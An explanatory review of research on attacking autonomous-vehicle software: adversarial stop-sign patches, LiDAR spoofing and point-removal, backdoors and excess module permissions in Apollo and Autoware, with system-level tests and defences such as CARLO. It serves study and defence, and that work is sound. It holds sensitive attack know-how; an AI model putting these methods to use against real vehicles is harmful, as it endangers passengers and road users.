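# Security of the AI software in production self-driving systems: perception, sensor fusion, localisation, prediction and planning

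## The parts of a driving stack and the ways to attack them

A self-driving vehicle's driving stack is the full chain of software that controls it, from the first sensor reading to the final commands to steer, brake or accelerate. In the classic modular design, separate programs detect objects, combine readings from different sensors, work out where the vehicle is, predict what other road users will do and plan a path. Much of this depends on machine learning models, and an attacker can cause these models to make errors by altering their input. Since 2017, a research field has developed to study what such errors, and cruder kinds of tampering, can do to a vehicle. *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"; Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) collected 53 papers from the field's first five years, 48 of which presented new attacks.

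### One braking decision

Suppose a van has stopped in the lane ahead of a driverless taxi. The taxi has cameras, radar and LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures the distance to surrounding surfaces. The cameras produce images, the radar produces echoes that give distance and speed, and each LiDAR scan produces a set of 3D points called a point cloud. The sensors deliver data at different rates. Version 3.0 of Apollo, the open driving stack of the Chinese company Baidu, received radar data every 10 milliseconds, camera images about every 33 and LiDAR scans every 100.

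Detection takes a single image or scan and returns a list of objects, each with a class, a position and a size. Tracking matches the detections in each new list to earlier ones and keeps a record of each object across successive frames, called a track. The van's speed, here zero, comes from its track. Chen's *On the Cyber-Physical Security of Connected and Autonomous Driving Systems* describes a layout for industry-grade stacks in which camera, LiDAR and radar each have their own detection and tracking, and multi-sensor fusion then merges the three results into one list of obstacles. Other detectors detect lanes, signs and traffic lights.

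The list of obstacles is of little use without the taxi's position on the map, because a van 40 metres ahead may be in the taxi's lane or the next one. Localisation estimates the taxi's position and heading by combining satellite positioning, an inertial unit that senses acceleration and rotation, and often a match between the LiDAR scan and a stored map. Other components also depend on this estimate. Apollo's traffic-light detector uses the position and map to determine when and where in the camera image to look for a light, since searching every image in real time would take too much computation. A wrong position can therefore cause the vehicle to miss a red light as well as misjudge its lane.

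Prediction takes the obstacles and the vehicle's position and estimates the path each obstacle will probably follow over the next seconds. The van will probably stay put. Planning combines these predictions with the traffic-light states, the route, and the vehicle's position and state to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to every point. This step determines that the taxi should brake. Control turns the trajectory into throttle, brake and steering commands, and an interface passes them to the CAN bus, the network that connects a car's electronic units. The boundaries between modules vary. Autoware's *Architecture 1.0*, for example, places detection, tracking and prediction together under perception.

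Each program works from the output of the one before it. Apollo's planner uses the prediction output and does not go back to the LiDAR scan to check whether a van is there. If detection loses the van and no later step restores it, the planner computes a path as if the lane were clear. In Apollo 3.0, a module called Monitor checks all other modules and the hardware. When it finds a failure, a second module, Guardian, blocks the control commands and stops the car, gently if the ultrasonic sensors work and detect no obstacle, and hard if they do not respond. But Guardian responds to failures such as a crashed module, so it does not step in when a detector runs without fault and wrongly reports an empty lane. Of the attack aims that Shen and colleagues recorded, 96.3 per cent concerned this kind of error, in which a component's output is incorrect, and none concerned a component's availability.

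### Apollo, Autoware and openpilot

Most of the experiments use three open stacks, which have public source code and run real vehicles. Baidu's release notes for Apollo describe version 3.0 as ready for low-speed driving on closed sites. They describe version 3.5 as able to handle complex urban roads, but advise testing it alongside Apollo's engineers. The Apolong, a driverless minibus without a steering wheel, ran on version 3.0. Baidu also operates the Apollo Go taxis, which serve Beijing, Wuhan and other cities according to Apollo's *Autonomous Driving*, but the shared brand does not prove that the taxis run the public code.

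Autoware's main industrial backer is the Tokyo company TIER IV. Its best-documented service is a bus line in Ishikawa Prefecture, which began paid operation in March 2024 and had carried more than 18,000 passengers by the end of February 2025, as TIER IV reported. A Suzuki Solio running Autoware has shuttled between government buildings in central Tokyo since November 2025, on a route of about 3.5 kilometres, according to ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International. TIER IV (2026) has since announced full-size Isuzu buses. The newest release, Autoware 2.0, offers learned planning alongside the older rule-based planner, which remains the default. Its design includes a selector to check the candidate trajectories and choose among them, but according to Autoware's *Architecture design*, the selector does not run yet.

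The third stack, openpilot, is made by the company comma. Owners fit a small device to a car they already have, and the software controls steering and speed while they watch. In February 2026, comma's list in *openpilot supports 325+ vehicles* covered models across much of the US market. Recent versions have replaced most of the modules described above with a single learned driving model, as comma explains in *openpilot 0.11*.

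The harm a mistake can do depends partly on whether a human driver is there to correct it. The Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) grades automation from 0 to 5. At Level 1 the system controls either steering or speed. At Level 2, which includes openpilot and Tesla's Autopilot, it controls both under a driver's constant supervision. At Level 3 the driver may look away but must take over when the system asks. A Level 4 system needs no driver within set limits, such as certain roads, and Level 5 has no such limits. The same vehicle can operate at different levels in different places. Vesti.bg's *Автономният автобус, който шофира сам* reports on a University of Tokyo bus that drives at Level 4 on about 700 metres of its 2.6-kilometre route and at Level 2 on the rest. An attack at Level 2 has to do its damage before an attentive driver corrects it, while a Level 4 vehicle may have nobody on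 board to do so.

Researchers study these stacks rather than the software of the large robotaxi companies mainly because they have access to them. They can read the code, run it in a simulator, feed it altered inputs thousands of times and repeat each other's tests. There is also some evidence that the results may apply to other systems. Chen reports that his group's disclosures led more than 30 companies in autonomous driving to start investigations, although this does not mean that they found the flaw. However, the tested code can differ from what commercial vehicles run. According to the disclaimer in Apollo's README, the public code holds only models, algorithms and processes, and developers add cybersecurity defences when they build a commercial product. Many experiments also used Apollo releases from 2018 and 2019, while Baidu had moved the platform to version 10.0 by December 2024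 (Gopal, 2024, *Baidu Apollo Open Platform upgraded to version 10.0*).

### Adversarial examples, and why a road is harder than a screen

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a learned model gives a wrong output. Let f be the model, x an input such as a camera image, and y the correct output, say "stop sign, here". A loss function L measures how far the model's output lies from the correct one; training makes it small. The attacker looks for a change δ that makes it large:

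maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The altered input x + δ is the adversarial example. The bound ε keeps the change small enough that a person would still see a stop sign. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer, such as a speed-limit sign, instead minimises the loss towards that answer. If the model's internals are open, the search is routine, because the attacker can compute gradients as a developer does in training and use them to adjust the image instead of the model.

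The formula assumes that the attacker can set every pixel, which nobody can do on a road. The attacker controls only a printed patch or a shaped object, and distance, haze, glare and the camera's lens all affect how it appears in the image. The image also changes as the car moves, so a pattern tuned to one image may do nothing in the next. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 50 metres in 3.6 seconds, and a camera taking 30 images a second records about 108 images in that time. As the car approaches a sign from 50 metres to 10 metres away, the sign becomes five times as wide in the image.

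The usual remedy is to optimise over many views at once, a method that goes by the name of expectation over transformations. Let T be a range of conditions the patch will meet (distances, viewing angles, brightness, blur) and t one condition drawn from it at random. The attacker then solves

maximise E[ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ] over all permitted δ, with t drawn from T

where E stands for the average over the draws. In practice the attacker samples a batch of conditions, computes the loss under each, and improves δ against the average. The meaning of "permitted" changes too. It no longer means a faint change across the whole image but a change confined to the patch, in colours a printer can produce, and the patch may be quite visible. Two things follow for anyone reading the results. A patch can only be expected to work under conditions that resemble T. And a high average still leaves room for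 many single images in which the attack fails, which matters in a system that looks thirty times a second.

At first it was unclear whether any attack could survive all this. A 2017 paper by Lu and colleagues, cited by Shen and colleagues, held that there was "no need to worry" about adversarial examples in object detection for autonomous vehicles. But in 2018 two papers demonstrated physical attacks on camera detectors.

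### Three routes to a wrong output

An attacker can alter the scene (63.0 per cent of the attacks that Shen and colleagues surveyed), feed a sensor false signals (27.8 per cent) or compromise the software (11.1 per cent). A few of the attacks combined two of these methods.

A physical-world attack alters the scene around the vehicle and leaves the vehicle untouched. Researchers have put posters, patches and camouflage on stop signs, cars, clothes and the road. They have also 3D-printed objects whose shapes are designed to mislead a LiDAR detector. One experiment used position alone. A drone held a board at a chosen point in the air, and the LiDAR detector missed the vehicle in front. A poster appeals to attackers because it requires no electronics and works on every vehicle that passes, but it also stays behind as evidence.

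Spoofing means sending a sensor false signals that it accepts as real measurements. Laser pulses can add points to a LiDAR scan, a transmitter can create radar echoes of objects that do not exist, and fake satellite signals can shift the position a receiver computes. Researchers have also dazzled cameras with lasers and infrared light, and used sound to disturb the motion sensors that steady a camera's image. According to Chen, researchers have found spoofing or jamming attacks on every popular type of sensor in autonomous driving. The attacker usually needs equipment within range of the target vehicle at the time of the attack, and the stack may receive data that no arrangement of objects in the street could have produced.

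Compromising the software itself requires access to the running system or to its development. An attacker might plant a backdoor in the training data, so that a model behaves normally until a chosen trigger appears. Or the attacker might take over one module and use its connection to the others. *AVGuardian* (Hong, Kloosterman and colleagues, 2020) studied how far an attacker could get from one compromised module.

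Modules in Apollo and Autoware communicate by publishing messages on named topics, which other modules subscribe to. Permissions cover whole messages, so a module can often read fields it never uses or rewrite fields it is only supposed to copy from elsewhere. Hong and colleagues counted 60 to 80 message types in these systems, some with dozens of fields. Their analysis tool found 520 cases of unneeded read permission and 61 of unneeded write permission in Apollo 5.0. Autoware had the same problem, and one of its nodes could rewrite steering, brake and gear commands that it was only supposed to pass along.

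Most of these excess rights are harmless in themselves, but the team identified nine with serious consequences for safety or privacy. One concerns the driver software for satellite positioning, which copies the vehicle's position and orientation into a message that perception uses to place obstacles. The team falsified the copied values so that perception placed an obstacle outside the taxi's lane, and the simulated vehicle drove into it. In a second attack, they caused a collision by tampering with the LiDAR driver so that perception received an empty scan and detected no obstacle. The team tested both attacks in Apollo's own simulator by replaying sensor recordings from Apollo's test drives in Sunnyvale, California. Without the tampering, the simulated car braked and stopped in time. Another excess right allowed a compromised module to read the vehicle's identification number.

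Baidu confirmed the findings as valid under the threat model of Hong and colleagues, who assumed that the attacker already controlled one module completely. That assumption is open to question, because they did not break into a module themselves. They defended it by pointing to Apollo's change history, which contains repairs of memory errors in the drivers they used. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some further support in *Unveiling Security Weaknesses in Autonomous Driving Systems*, for which they ran an automated code checker over successive versions of Apollo, Autoware and the simulator AirSim. Integer overflows, in which a number grows too large for its memory slot, made up 59.6 per cent of the weaknesses and poor checking of inputs 16.1 per cent, and many weaknesses stayed in the code for more than six months. However, a checker of this kind flags suspicious patterns, and an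 attacker could exploit only some of them. Removing the modules' excess rights added little delay in a prototype that enforced permissions field by field, with digital signatures on copied values. The average time from localisation to control command rose from 110 to 118 milliseconds.

### What the attacker knows and wants

A white-box attack is designed with full knowledge of the target's code, model weights and sensor parameters. A grey-box attack is designed without part of this knowledge, typically the weights, though some grey-box attacks still need the confidence score that the model attaches to each detection. A black-box attack is designed without access to any of the internals, so the designer must either develop it on their own model and hope that it transfers to the target, or use a method that needs no model. Two thirds of the attacks in the survey by Shen and colleagues were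 white-box, 24.1 per cent were grey-box and 9.3 per cent were black-box.

The white-box assumption is realistic for open stacks, since anyone can download the code, but it is a strong assumption for a closed commercial car. A successful white-box attack on Apollo shows that the design can fail, and roughly the best result an attacker could hope for against a similar design. It does not measure how often an outsider would succeed against a car whose software has never been public.

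Most attacks aim to cause a collision, a traffic violation or immobilisation. An attacker may try to cause a collision by hiding a van from the detector, making the stack misjudge the van's position, or steering the self-driving vehicle out of its lane. Traffic violations include driving past a hidden stop sign or through a red light that the stack classifies as green. A false obstacle or a light that seems permanently red can immobilise a vehicle in the road and block the traffic behind it. Immobilisation exploits the stack's caution, so making the planner more cautious does not prevent it. A few attacks instead target private data, such as the vehicle's location.

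More than 86 per cent of the works in the survey targeted perception, most of them the camera, and none studied prediction or planning. That has since changed, but the early focus on perception still limits the evidence, because a wrong output from a detector is several steps away from a wrong movement of the car.

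## When a component error becomes a driving error

When a detector misses a stop sign, that component-level error does not automatically cause the system-level error of driving through the junction. Shen and colleagues describe two gaps that an attack has to cross. The first is between what an attacker can physically do, such as putting up stickers or shining lasers, and the pixel values or 3D points that the model receives. The second is between the model's wrong output and the vehicle's movement. A wrong output may not change the movement because the missed object is still too far away to affect braking, or because the tracker retains the object through the frames in which the detector misses it.

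### What the argument needs

"The detector is fooled, so the car is unsafe" sounds like a single step. For a stop sign it needs at least five premises:

1. An attacker can make and place an object that produces the altered input in the car's camera.
2. The detector then misses the sign over the distances, angles and lighting of a real approach.
3. Nothing else in the stack supplies the sign, such as an existing track or a stored map.
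4. The planner receives no stop sign until the car can no longer stop at the line.
5. Crossing the line leads to harm.

Testing whether an adversarial object can be made takes only a printer and a camera, and counting missed detections frame by frame tests part of the claim that it fools the detector. Testing claims about its effect on tracks, maps and braking requires running the whole driving stack in closed loop. Harm also depends on traffic, because a car that illegally crosses an empty junction hits no one.

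*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) questions the argument on different grounds. Signs blow over in the wind, some junctions lack the sign they should have, and no detector is perfect, so designers must already build cars that handle a missing stop sign safely. This is a good argument about how stacks should work, but weaker evidence of how they do work. The paper also points out that an attacker could put a bag over the sign with far less effort than computing a patch. However, a bag also hides the sign from human drivers, who may report it. *ShapeShifter* (2018), one of the first physical attacks on a detector, used conspicuous patches but predicted that people would probably still read the sign correctly.

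Few researchers had tested the later premises when Shen and colleagues surveyed the field. Their tables list 53 papers as 63 entries, because some papers attack several components or also propose a defence. Of these entries, 90.5 per cent included a component-level test, but only 16, or 25.4 per cent, included a system-level test. Among entries on camera object detection, the most studied component, only 7.4 per cent did. By contrast, every attack paper in a comparable survey of drone security tested the whole system, as did 94 per cent of those on speech and speaker recognition. Cost explains part of the difference. A self-driving test vehicle cost about $250,000, and a simulator, though much cheaper, needs considerable work before it can reproduce an attack.

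Those percentages cover papers published mainly from 2017 to 2021, but later researchers have made the same complaint. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) still calls the missing end-to-end view a critical gap. It maps how sensor errors pass from module to module, identifies 12 overlooked ways to attack, and confirms several of them in proof-of-concept experiments. *METADV* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise criticises existing studies for often using isolated, static settings, and offers a test platform that links a simulator to physical vehicles. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks that lead to system-level failures. It draws on 21 papers selected for their system-level relevance, so that count cannot be used to update the 25.4 per cent figure.

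### The dispute of 2017

Researchers first debated whether a printed pattern could fool a detector from a moving car at all. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) computed altered stop signs with three standard methods, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. The printed signs were small, so these distances were equivalent to a few metres from a real sign. With one method, the detector found the altered signs 45 per cent as often as clean prints at 0.5 metres and 96 per cent as often at 1.5 metres, so the attack had almost no effect at the longer distance.

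The team then attached larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely made a mistake. In one case it labelled the sign a sports ball in two frames and classified it correctly in the rest. They concluded from this that a car could simply take a majority vote over recent frames.

The experiment was limited because none of the three methods optimised the pattern over a range of distances, and because the detector found only 65 per cent of even the clean prints from 0.5 metres and 28 per cent from 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues left open whether someone could design a pattern that worked under most viewing conditions.

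Within about a week, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye and Sutskever, 2017) answered with images optimised over many transformations, which kept fooling a classifier as scale and viewpoint changed. OpenAI's *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) showed that an ordinary adversarial picture of a cat could fail when enlarged by a factor of only 1.002. A classifier only has to name what an image shows, while a detector must also find the object in the scene. In October the Illinois group used this difference to defend its position. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reports that a sign designed to fool a classifier given neatly cropped images did not fool two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN.

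By December 2017, three members of the same group had fooled both detectors. The attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) needed large alterations, but it also worked on some physical objects. In 2018, *ShapeShifter* and *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* used a poster or a few stickers to make detectors ignore stop signs. The claim that printed patterns could not fool detectors had been refuted in less than a year, but the argument from repeated frames was harder to dismiss.

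### Seventy-one frames

Some arithmetic shows why. Suppose a car travels at 40 km/h, or 11.1 metres per second, and brakes at 3 m/s². Its stopping distance is

d = v² / 2a = 11.1² / (2 × 3) ≈ 21 metres

If the camera can detect the sign from 60 metres, the car covers about 39 metres before it has to brake. That takes 3.5 seconds, or about 71 frames at 20 frames a second. Let the patch hide the sign in each frame with probability 0.9, independently of every other frame. The probability that it hides the sign in all of them is

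0.9⁷¹ ≈ 0.0006

A patch that succeeds in 90 per cent of frames would hide the sign for the whole approach less than once in 1,700 attempts.

This calculation assumes that one detection is enough to make the car stop, but many trackers start a track only after several detections in a row. If the tracker needs four, the same patch, with a success rate of 0.9 per frame, keeps the sign untracked on more than 99 per cent of approaches. If a track already exists and the tracker deletes it only after 40 consecutive misses, the patch causes a deletion at that rate on about 6 per cent of approaches.

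The other doubtful assumption is that errors in successive frames are independent. At 40 km/h the car moves 56 centimetres between frames. The patch, light and lens stay the same and the sign barely changes size, so the model applies the same weights to a nearly identical image, and a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. Lu and colleagues found that ordinary detector errors were "quite random" and adversarial effects "quite consistent", and used this difference to tell them apart.

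This consistency can greatly help the attacker. A patch that works in every frame on nine approaches out of ten and in no frame on the tenth, perhaps because of glare, still has an average miss rate of 0.9, but it hides the sign for the whole approach 90 per cent of the time instead of 0.06 per cent. Real patches presumably fall between these extremes. Correlation can also work against the attacker, because a patch that fails at 25 metres will tend to fail in a whole run of frames around that distance, giving the tracker the consecutive detections it needs.

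### Testing the whole approach

Shen and colleagues built the simulation platform PASS to make system-level tests easier. They used it to test three stop-sign attacks (ShapeShifter; Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2; and Seeing Isn't Believing, or SIB) under 45 combinations of five speeds, three lighting conditions and three kinds of weather. Each attack ran against a stack with detection, tracking, planning and control. The team varied how the stack estimated the distance to the sign and whether it also took the sign from a map.

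ShapeShifter made the detector miss the sign in more than 90 per cent of frames within 10 metres. Even so, the simulated car ran the sign only at 10 mph (16 km/h), and only in two of the three versions of the stack. From 15 to 30 mph it always stopped in time. RP2 and SIB caused no violations at any speed.

The patches worked best at close range, when the stack was already tracking the sign. The tracker deleted a track only after 40 consecutive missed detections, which took two seconds. A car covers about 9 metres in that time at 10 mph and about 27 metres at 30 mph, so only the slower car was close to the sign long enough for the tracker to delete the track before the car had to brake.

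Forty frames is a generous setting, however. Apollo's tracker deletes an object after six missed frames and Autoware's after five, according to *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023). The PASS team also could not reproduce SIB and drew its misses at random from the published success rates, so light and weather did not affect that attack. To check the simulator, they compared ShapeShifter's effect there with its effect in 20 real drives past a printed sign, and found an average correlation of 0.75 in the detector's confidence. The agreement is decent, but all the drives were at 10 mph.

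Wang and colleagues printed full-size signs, filmed them beside a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and measured how often each detector found them in nine distance bands. They then removed the sign from a simulated stack's detections as often as the detectors had missed it in each band. The stack combined a standard tracker with a planner from Apollo and speed control of the kind openpilot uses. None of the five pairings of attack and detector caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, although the attacks hid the sign in about 45 per cent of frames on average and RP2 hid it in 71.2 per cent.

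That last figure overstates RP2's effect because it is an average over the nine distance bands, and the detector, YOLOv2, did not detect even an untouched sign in the five bands beyond 20 metres. YOLOv2's miss rate for the untouched sign, calculated the same way, is about 66 per cent, so most of the attack's apparent success was due to the detector's short range.

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's approach to the sign. A sign of width L at distance D has width s = fL/D in the image, where f is the camera's focal length. At constant speed, the number of frames in which the sign appears at about size s is proportional to 1/s², so the sign appears small in far more frames than it appears large. Earlier attacks had given all sizes equal weight. The redesigned attacks used the realistic distribution and concentrated on the distances at which a detection could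 still change the outcome. A detection within the braking distance comes too late, and a sign beyond the detector's range would be missed even without the patch.

The table gives results for the three redesigned pairings, two of which use a more recent attack called FTE. A dash marks a speed excluded because the car did not reliably stop even for an untouched sign.

| Attack and detector | Average miss rate, original → redesigned | Violations at 25 mph | Violations at 30 mph | Violations at 35 mph |
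|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 on YOLOv2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 0% → 100% | – | – |
| FTE on YOLOv3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 0% → 40% | 0% → 100% | – |
| FTE on YOLOv5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 0% → 10% | 0% → 80% | 0% → 100% |

The redesigned attack on YOLOv5 made the car run the sign every time at 35 mph, even though its average miss rate was lower than that of the original RP2, which caused no violations. The 10 per cent result at 25 mph required a further adjustment to the patch. Speed had the opposite effect from the one in PASS. A faster car must begin to brake further from the sign, where the redesigned patches worked best, whereas ShapeShifter had worked best close up. An attack's success depends on whether the patch works during the seconds before the car has to brake, so neither experiment supports a general rule that slow or fast cars are safer.

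Gentler braking has a similar effect to higher speed, because it also means the car must start braking further from the sign. In another test at 35 mph, the original FTE attack caused no violations when the car could brake at 6 m/s². At 3.4 m/s², it succeeded in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracking settings and 50 per cent with Autoware's. The finding that older attacks never work therefore holds only for certain vehicle settings.

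It does not extend to pedestrians either. Wang and colleagues tested a T-shirt whose printed pattern hides its wearer from a detector. The original design led to a collision in about 47 per cent of simulated runs, and their redesign raised this to 82 per cent.

Each result comes from ten runs with a simulated vehicle, not a production car. Within each distance band, the simulation drew every miss independently, as in the calculation of the 71 frames. When a patch hides the sign in half the frames of a band, independent draws break up the long runs of misses that could delete a track. The simulation may therefore understate the effect on a real road of a patch that hides the sign consistently.

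## False and hidden objects in LiDAR and radar

A LiDAR measures distance directly with its own laser pulses, while a camera-based detector infers distance from an image. The vehicle's safety depends on the assumption that every pulse the LiDAR's receiver registers is the sensor's own light reflected from a solid surface. A second laser of the right wavelength can make this assumption false by sending pulses that the receiver also registers.

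### Distance from an echo

The sensor emits a short infrared pulse and measures the time t until the echo returns. Light travels at speed c and covers the distance d twice, out and back, so

d = ct / 2

An echo from a wall 10 metres away arrives after 2 × 10 / (3 × 10⁸) seconds, or about 67 nanoseconds. Each further nanosecond of delay adds 15 centimetres to the distance. The Velodyne VLP-16, a rotating 16-beam sensor that most of the early attacks targeted, waits about 667 nanoseconds for each echo, long enough for one to return from 100 metres away. The sensor repeats this measurement at many vertical and horizontal angles to build a point cloud. Each point has three coordinates and an intensity, which is the strength of the echo.

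The receiver cannot distinguish an attacker's pulse from an echo. If the pulse arrives 67 nanoseconds after the sensor fired, the sensor records a point 10 metres away, even if the attacker's device is 30 metres away. To choose where a false point appears, the attacker has to know when and in which direction the sensor will fire next. Older sensors fire in a fixed sequence, so their timing is predictable. If the device only picks up a pulse and sends it back, the attacker doesn't have to predict the firing, but the false point cannot be closer to the sensor than the device is.

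A false pulse can remove a real point as well as add a false one. By default, most spinning sensors keep only the strongest echo for each pulse they fire. If the attacker's pulse is stronger than the echo from a pedestrian, the sensor records the false distance and discards the real one.

### From points to an obstacle

Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, describe how Apollo turned a point cloud into a list of obstacles. The software first used the map to discard points off the road. It then divided the area around the vehicle, out to 60 metres, into a top-down grid of 512 by 512 cells, each about 23 centimetres wide. For each cell it computed eight numbers, including the count of points, their mean and maximum height, and their mean intensity.

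A neural network took this grid as input. For each cell, it estimated the probability that the cell belonged to an obstacle, a confidence score, and the obstacle's centre, height and class. Apollo kept the cells with an obstacle probability above 0.5, joined them into clusters and dropped any cluster with an average confidence below 0.1. It fitted a box around the points in each remaining cluster, and the tracker linked the boxes from successive scans.

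No step in this chain checked whether a box contained as many points as a solid car should return at that distance. The grid also lost detail about height, so a cluster could include both the false points and reflections from the road surface. In one case, Cao and colleagues injected 20 false points and Apollo reported an obstacle made of 283 points, with the rest coming from the ground.

### Sixty false points

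However, arbitrary false points did not fool Apollo. Cao and colleagues could use their laser to place about 100 points within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees in a VLP-16 scan, and about 60 of those points were stable. They added such points to scans that Baidu had recorded on roads in Sunnyvale. They replayed measured patterns, moved them to 100 different directions and generated 100 random shapes, but Apollo never reported an obstacle.

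They then designed the pattern as an adversarial example. Instead of pixel values, the search could change only three things about a measured set of false points: its rotation, its distance and its height. It looked for the combination that would

minimise Σ w · (1 − o · p)

where the sum runs over the cells of the grid, o is the network's obstacle probability for a cell, p is its confidence and w is a weight that is largest at the spot where the attacker wants the false obstacle. A standard optimiser often got stuck, because the loss was noisy at a small scale and almost flat at a large one. Starting the search from many positions raised the average success rate from 18.9 to 43.3 per cent. These averages cover attacks with 20, 40 and 60 points. With 60 points, the rate was about 75 per cent for an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead.

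A tracker needs detections in successive scans, so a pattern designed for one scan is more useful to an attacker if it also works in the next. Cao and colleagues reused successful patterns on the following 15 scans, which cover about a second and a half. Patterns with 60 points still worked more than 75 per cent of the time on average.

The team replayed altered scans in Apollo 3.0 to see how the planner would respond. A false car ahead made the planner cut the speed from 43 km/h to zero within one second. In a second test, a false obstacle kept the vehicle stopped at a traffic light after the light turned green. Apollo can drive around a stationary obstacle, but by default it needs 15 metres to do so, and the false one was closer.

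The one-second stop is the planner's output in simulation and was not measured on a real car. It would require a deceleration of about 12 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can provide. Baidu's replay tool has no physics engine, so the simulated car moves exactly as planned. The study also assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of Apollo's network, and the team had measured the laser's capabilities indoors without aiming it at a moving car.

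### Why detectors accept so few points

A real car a few metres ahead returns about 2,000 points, yet 60 points could pass for a car. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) explained why in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. A car returns few points if it is far away or partly hidden by another car, and detectors have to recognise it in both situations. A network that learns to do so from the car's own points alone, without considering how far away the car is or what stands in front of it, will accept the same sparse points anywhere.

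The team tested this on KITTI, a public dataset of recorded drives. They moved the points of 100 partly hidden cars to an open spot 5 to 8 metres ahead of the vehicle. Three detectors of different design (the Apollo 5.0 detector, PointPillars and PointRCNN) still reported every car, and in 99.5 per cent of cases their confidence changed by less than 10 per cent. The same happened with cars that were originally more than 30 metres away. No real car could produce such a scan, because a solid car in plain view reflects all the beams that reach it.

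An attacker can exploit this without knowing anything about the network by copying the points of a partly hidden car or computing them from a 3D model. In a test on about 15,000 scans, such patterns succeeded over 80 per cent of the time on all three detectors when they had more than 60 points. The team also used the 2019 method to make 20 patterns that fooled Apollo 5.0, but all 20 failed on the other two detectors.

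The attack also became more effective as the detectors became more accurate during training. Retraining PointPillars on scans that contained false cars lowered the attack's success rate only from 83.6 to 70.1 per cent, and accuracy on the hardest real cars fell by more than 10 per cent. However, the evidence from actual lasers was limited to two finely controlled patterns, with 47 and 140 points, which the team produced in the laboratory and inserted into recorded scans. These patterns fooled the three detectors in 75 to 98 per cent of cases.

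Sun and colleagues proposed two defences based on the same physics. CARLO checks each reported car against the laser beams in its direction. If a beam returns from the road or a wall behind the box, it must have passed through the box, which a solid car would mostly prevent. CARLO therefore computes

g = points behind the box / all points in the directions that the box covers

The ratio is small for a real car and large for a sparse fake. Reflections from the ground sometimes make the two harder to tell apart, and in those cases CARLO runs a slower check that measures how much of the box's volume the beams crossed. The two checks together take about 8.5 milliseconds per vehicle on average. CARLO reduced the attack's mean success rate from about 80 to 5.5 per cent. At most 0.5 per cent of the cars it rejected were real, and all of those were at least 40 metres away.

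The other defence, sequential view fusion, builds the check into the detector. A first network processes the scan from the sensor's viewpoint, in which a hidden car appears right beside the object that hides it. This network gives each point a probability of belonging to a vehicle, and the 3D detector receives these probabilities along with the points. The defence reduced the attack's success rate to 2.3 per cent, but it requires retraining and lowered PointPillars' accuracy by 0.6 to 2.8 percentage points, depending on how hard the cars were to detect.

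Both defences withstood the team's adaptive attacks. But Sun and colleagues, whose own laser could inject 200 points, conceded that if an attacker could inject around 1,500 in the pattern of a real car, the detector would arguably have no way to tell the fake from a real one. Three years later, in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen*, Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues (2023) injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16's readings, in chosen shapes that included a car, a person and written text. With that many points, an attacker can make the detector report a nearby car without exploiting a weakness in it.

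In *Spoofing Detection for LiDAR in Autonomous Vehicles*, Hu, Liu and colleagues argue more generally that defences of this kind depend on the sensor's output being correct, so false points that fit their surroundings can pass every check. Hu and colleagues therefore look for signs of spoofing at the physical layer, before any detector processes the points.

### Objects in place of lasers

An attacker can also produce misleading points without a laser. *Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022) notes that a laser, a specially shaped object and an object in a chosen place can all produce the same false points. According to the survey *Security and Privacy in the Emerging Cyber-Physical World* (2021), researchers hid a whole car from a LiDAR detector with 80 per cent success by putting a specially designed object on the car's roof. In a 2021 paper, Zhu and colleagues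 asked whether arbitrary objects could be used to attack LiDAR perception. They searched for effective positions instead of effective shapes, as in the earlier example of the drone with a board.

In these attacks, the sensor receives genuine echoes and correctly measures a real surface. The network fails because the extra points change the pattern it uses to recognise a car. A sensor that rejects foreign laser pulses therefore offers no protection. CARLO does not help against hidden cars either, because it examines only the boxes that the detector reports.

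Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Real-Time Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, propose a filter between the sensor and the detector. A generative model estimates where a vehicle's surface should be, and the filter removes the points that nearby objects have added. It works without advance information about the objects' number, shape or position. The team reports high detection rates and little delay in simulated and physical tests.

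### Removing a real obstacle

A false car in the sensor data usually makes the vehicle stop, but hiding a real pedestrian can lead to a collision. Early removal attacks, which hide real objects, were limited. One blinded the sensor with a continuous beam, but hid only a metal plate about 40 centimetres across for less than four seconds.

*You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes a more effective way to hide objects by exploiting a routine filter. LiDARs and driving stacks discard points very close to the sensor, usually within a metre, because reflections from rain or the car's own roof would otherwise look like obstacles. The attacker sends a strong false pulse timed to appear inside this zone. The sensor keeps it instead of a pedestrian's weaker echo, and the filter then deletes it, so neither reaches the detector.

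The width of the gap depends on the horizontal angle θ that the attack covers and the distance d to the obstacle:

w = 2d · sin(θ/2)

An attack that covers 10 degrees removes a strip about 1.7 metres wide at a distance of 10 metres. The team removed all points across 45 degrees in an indoor test with the laser 2.5 metres from a VLP-16.

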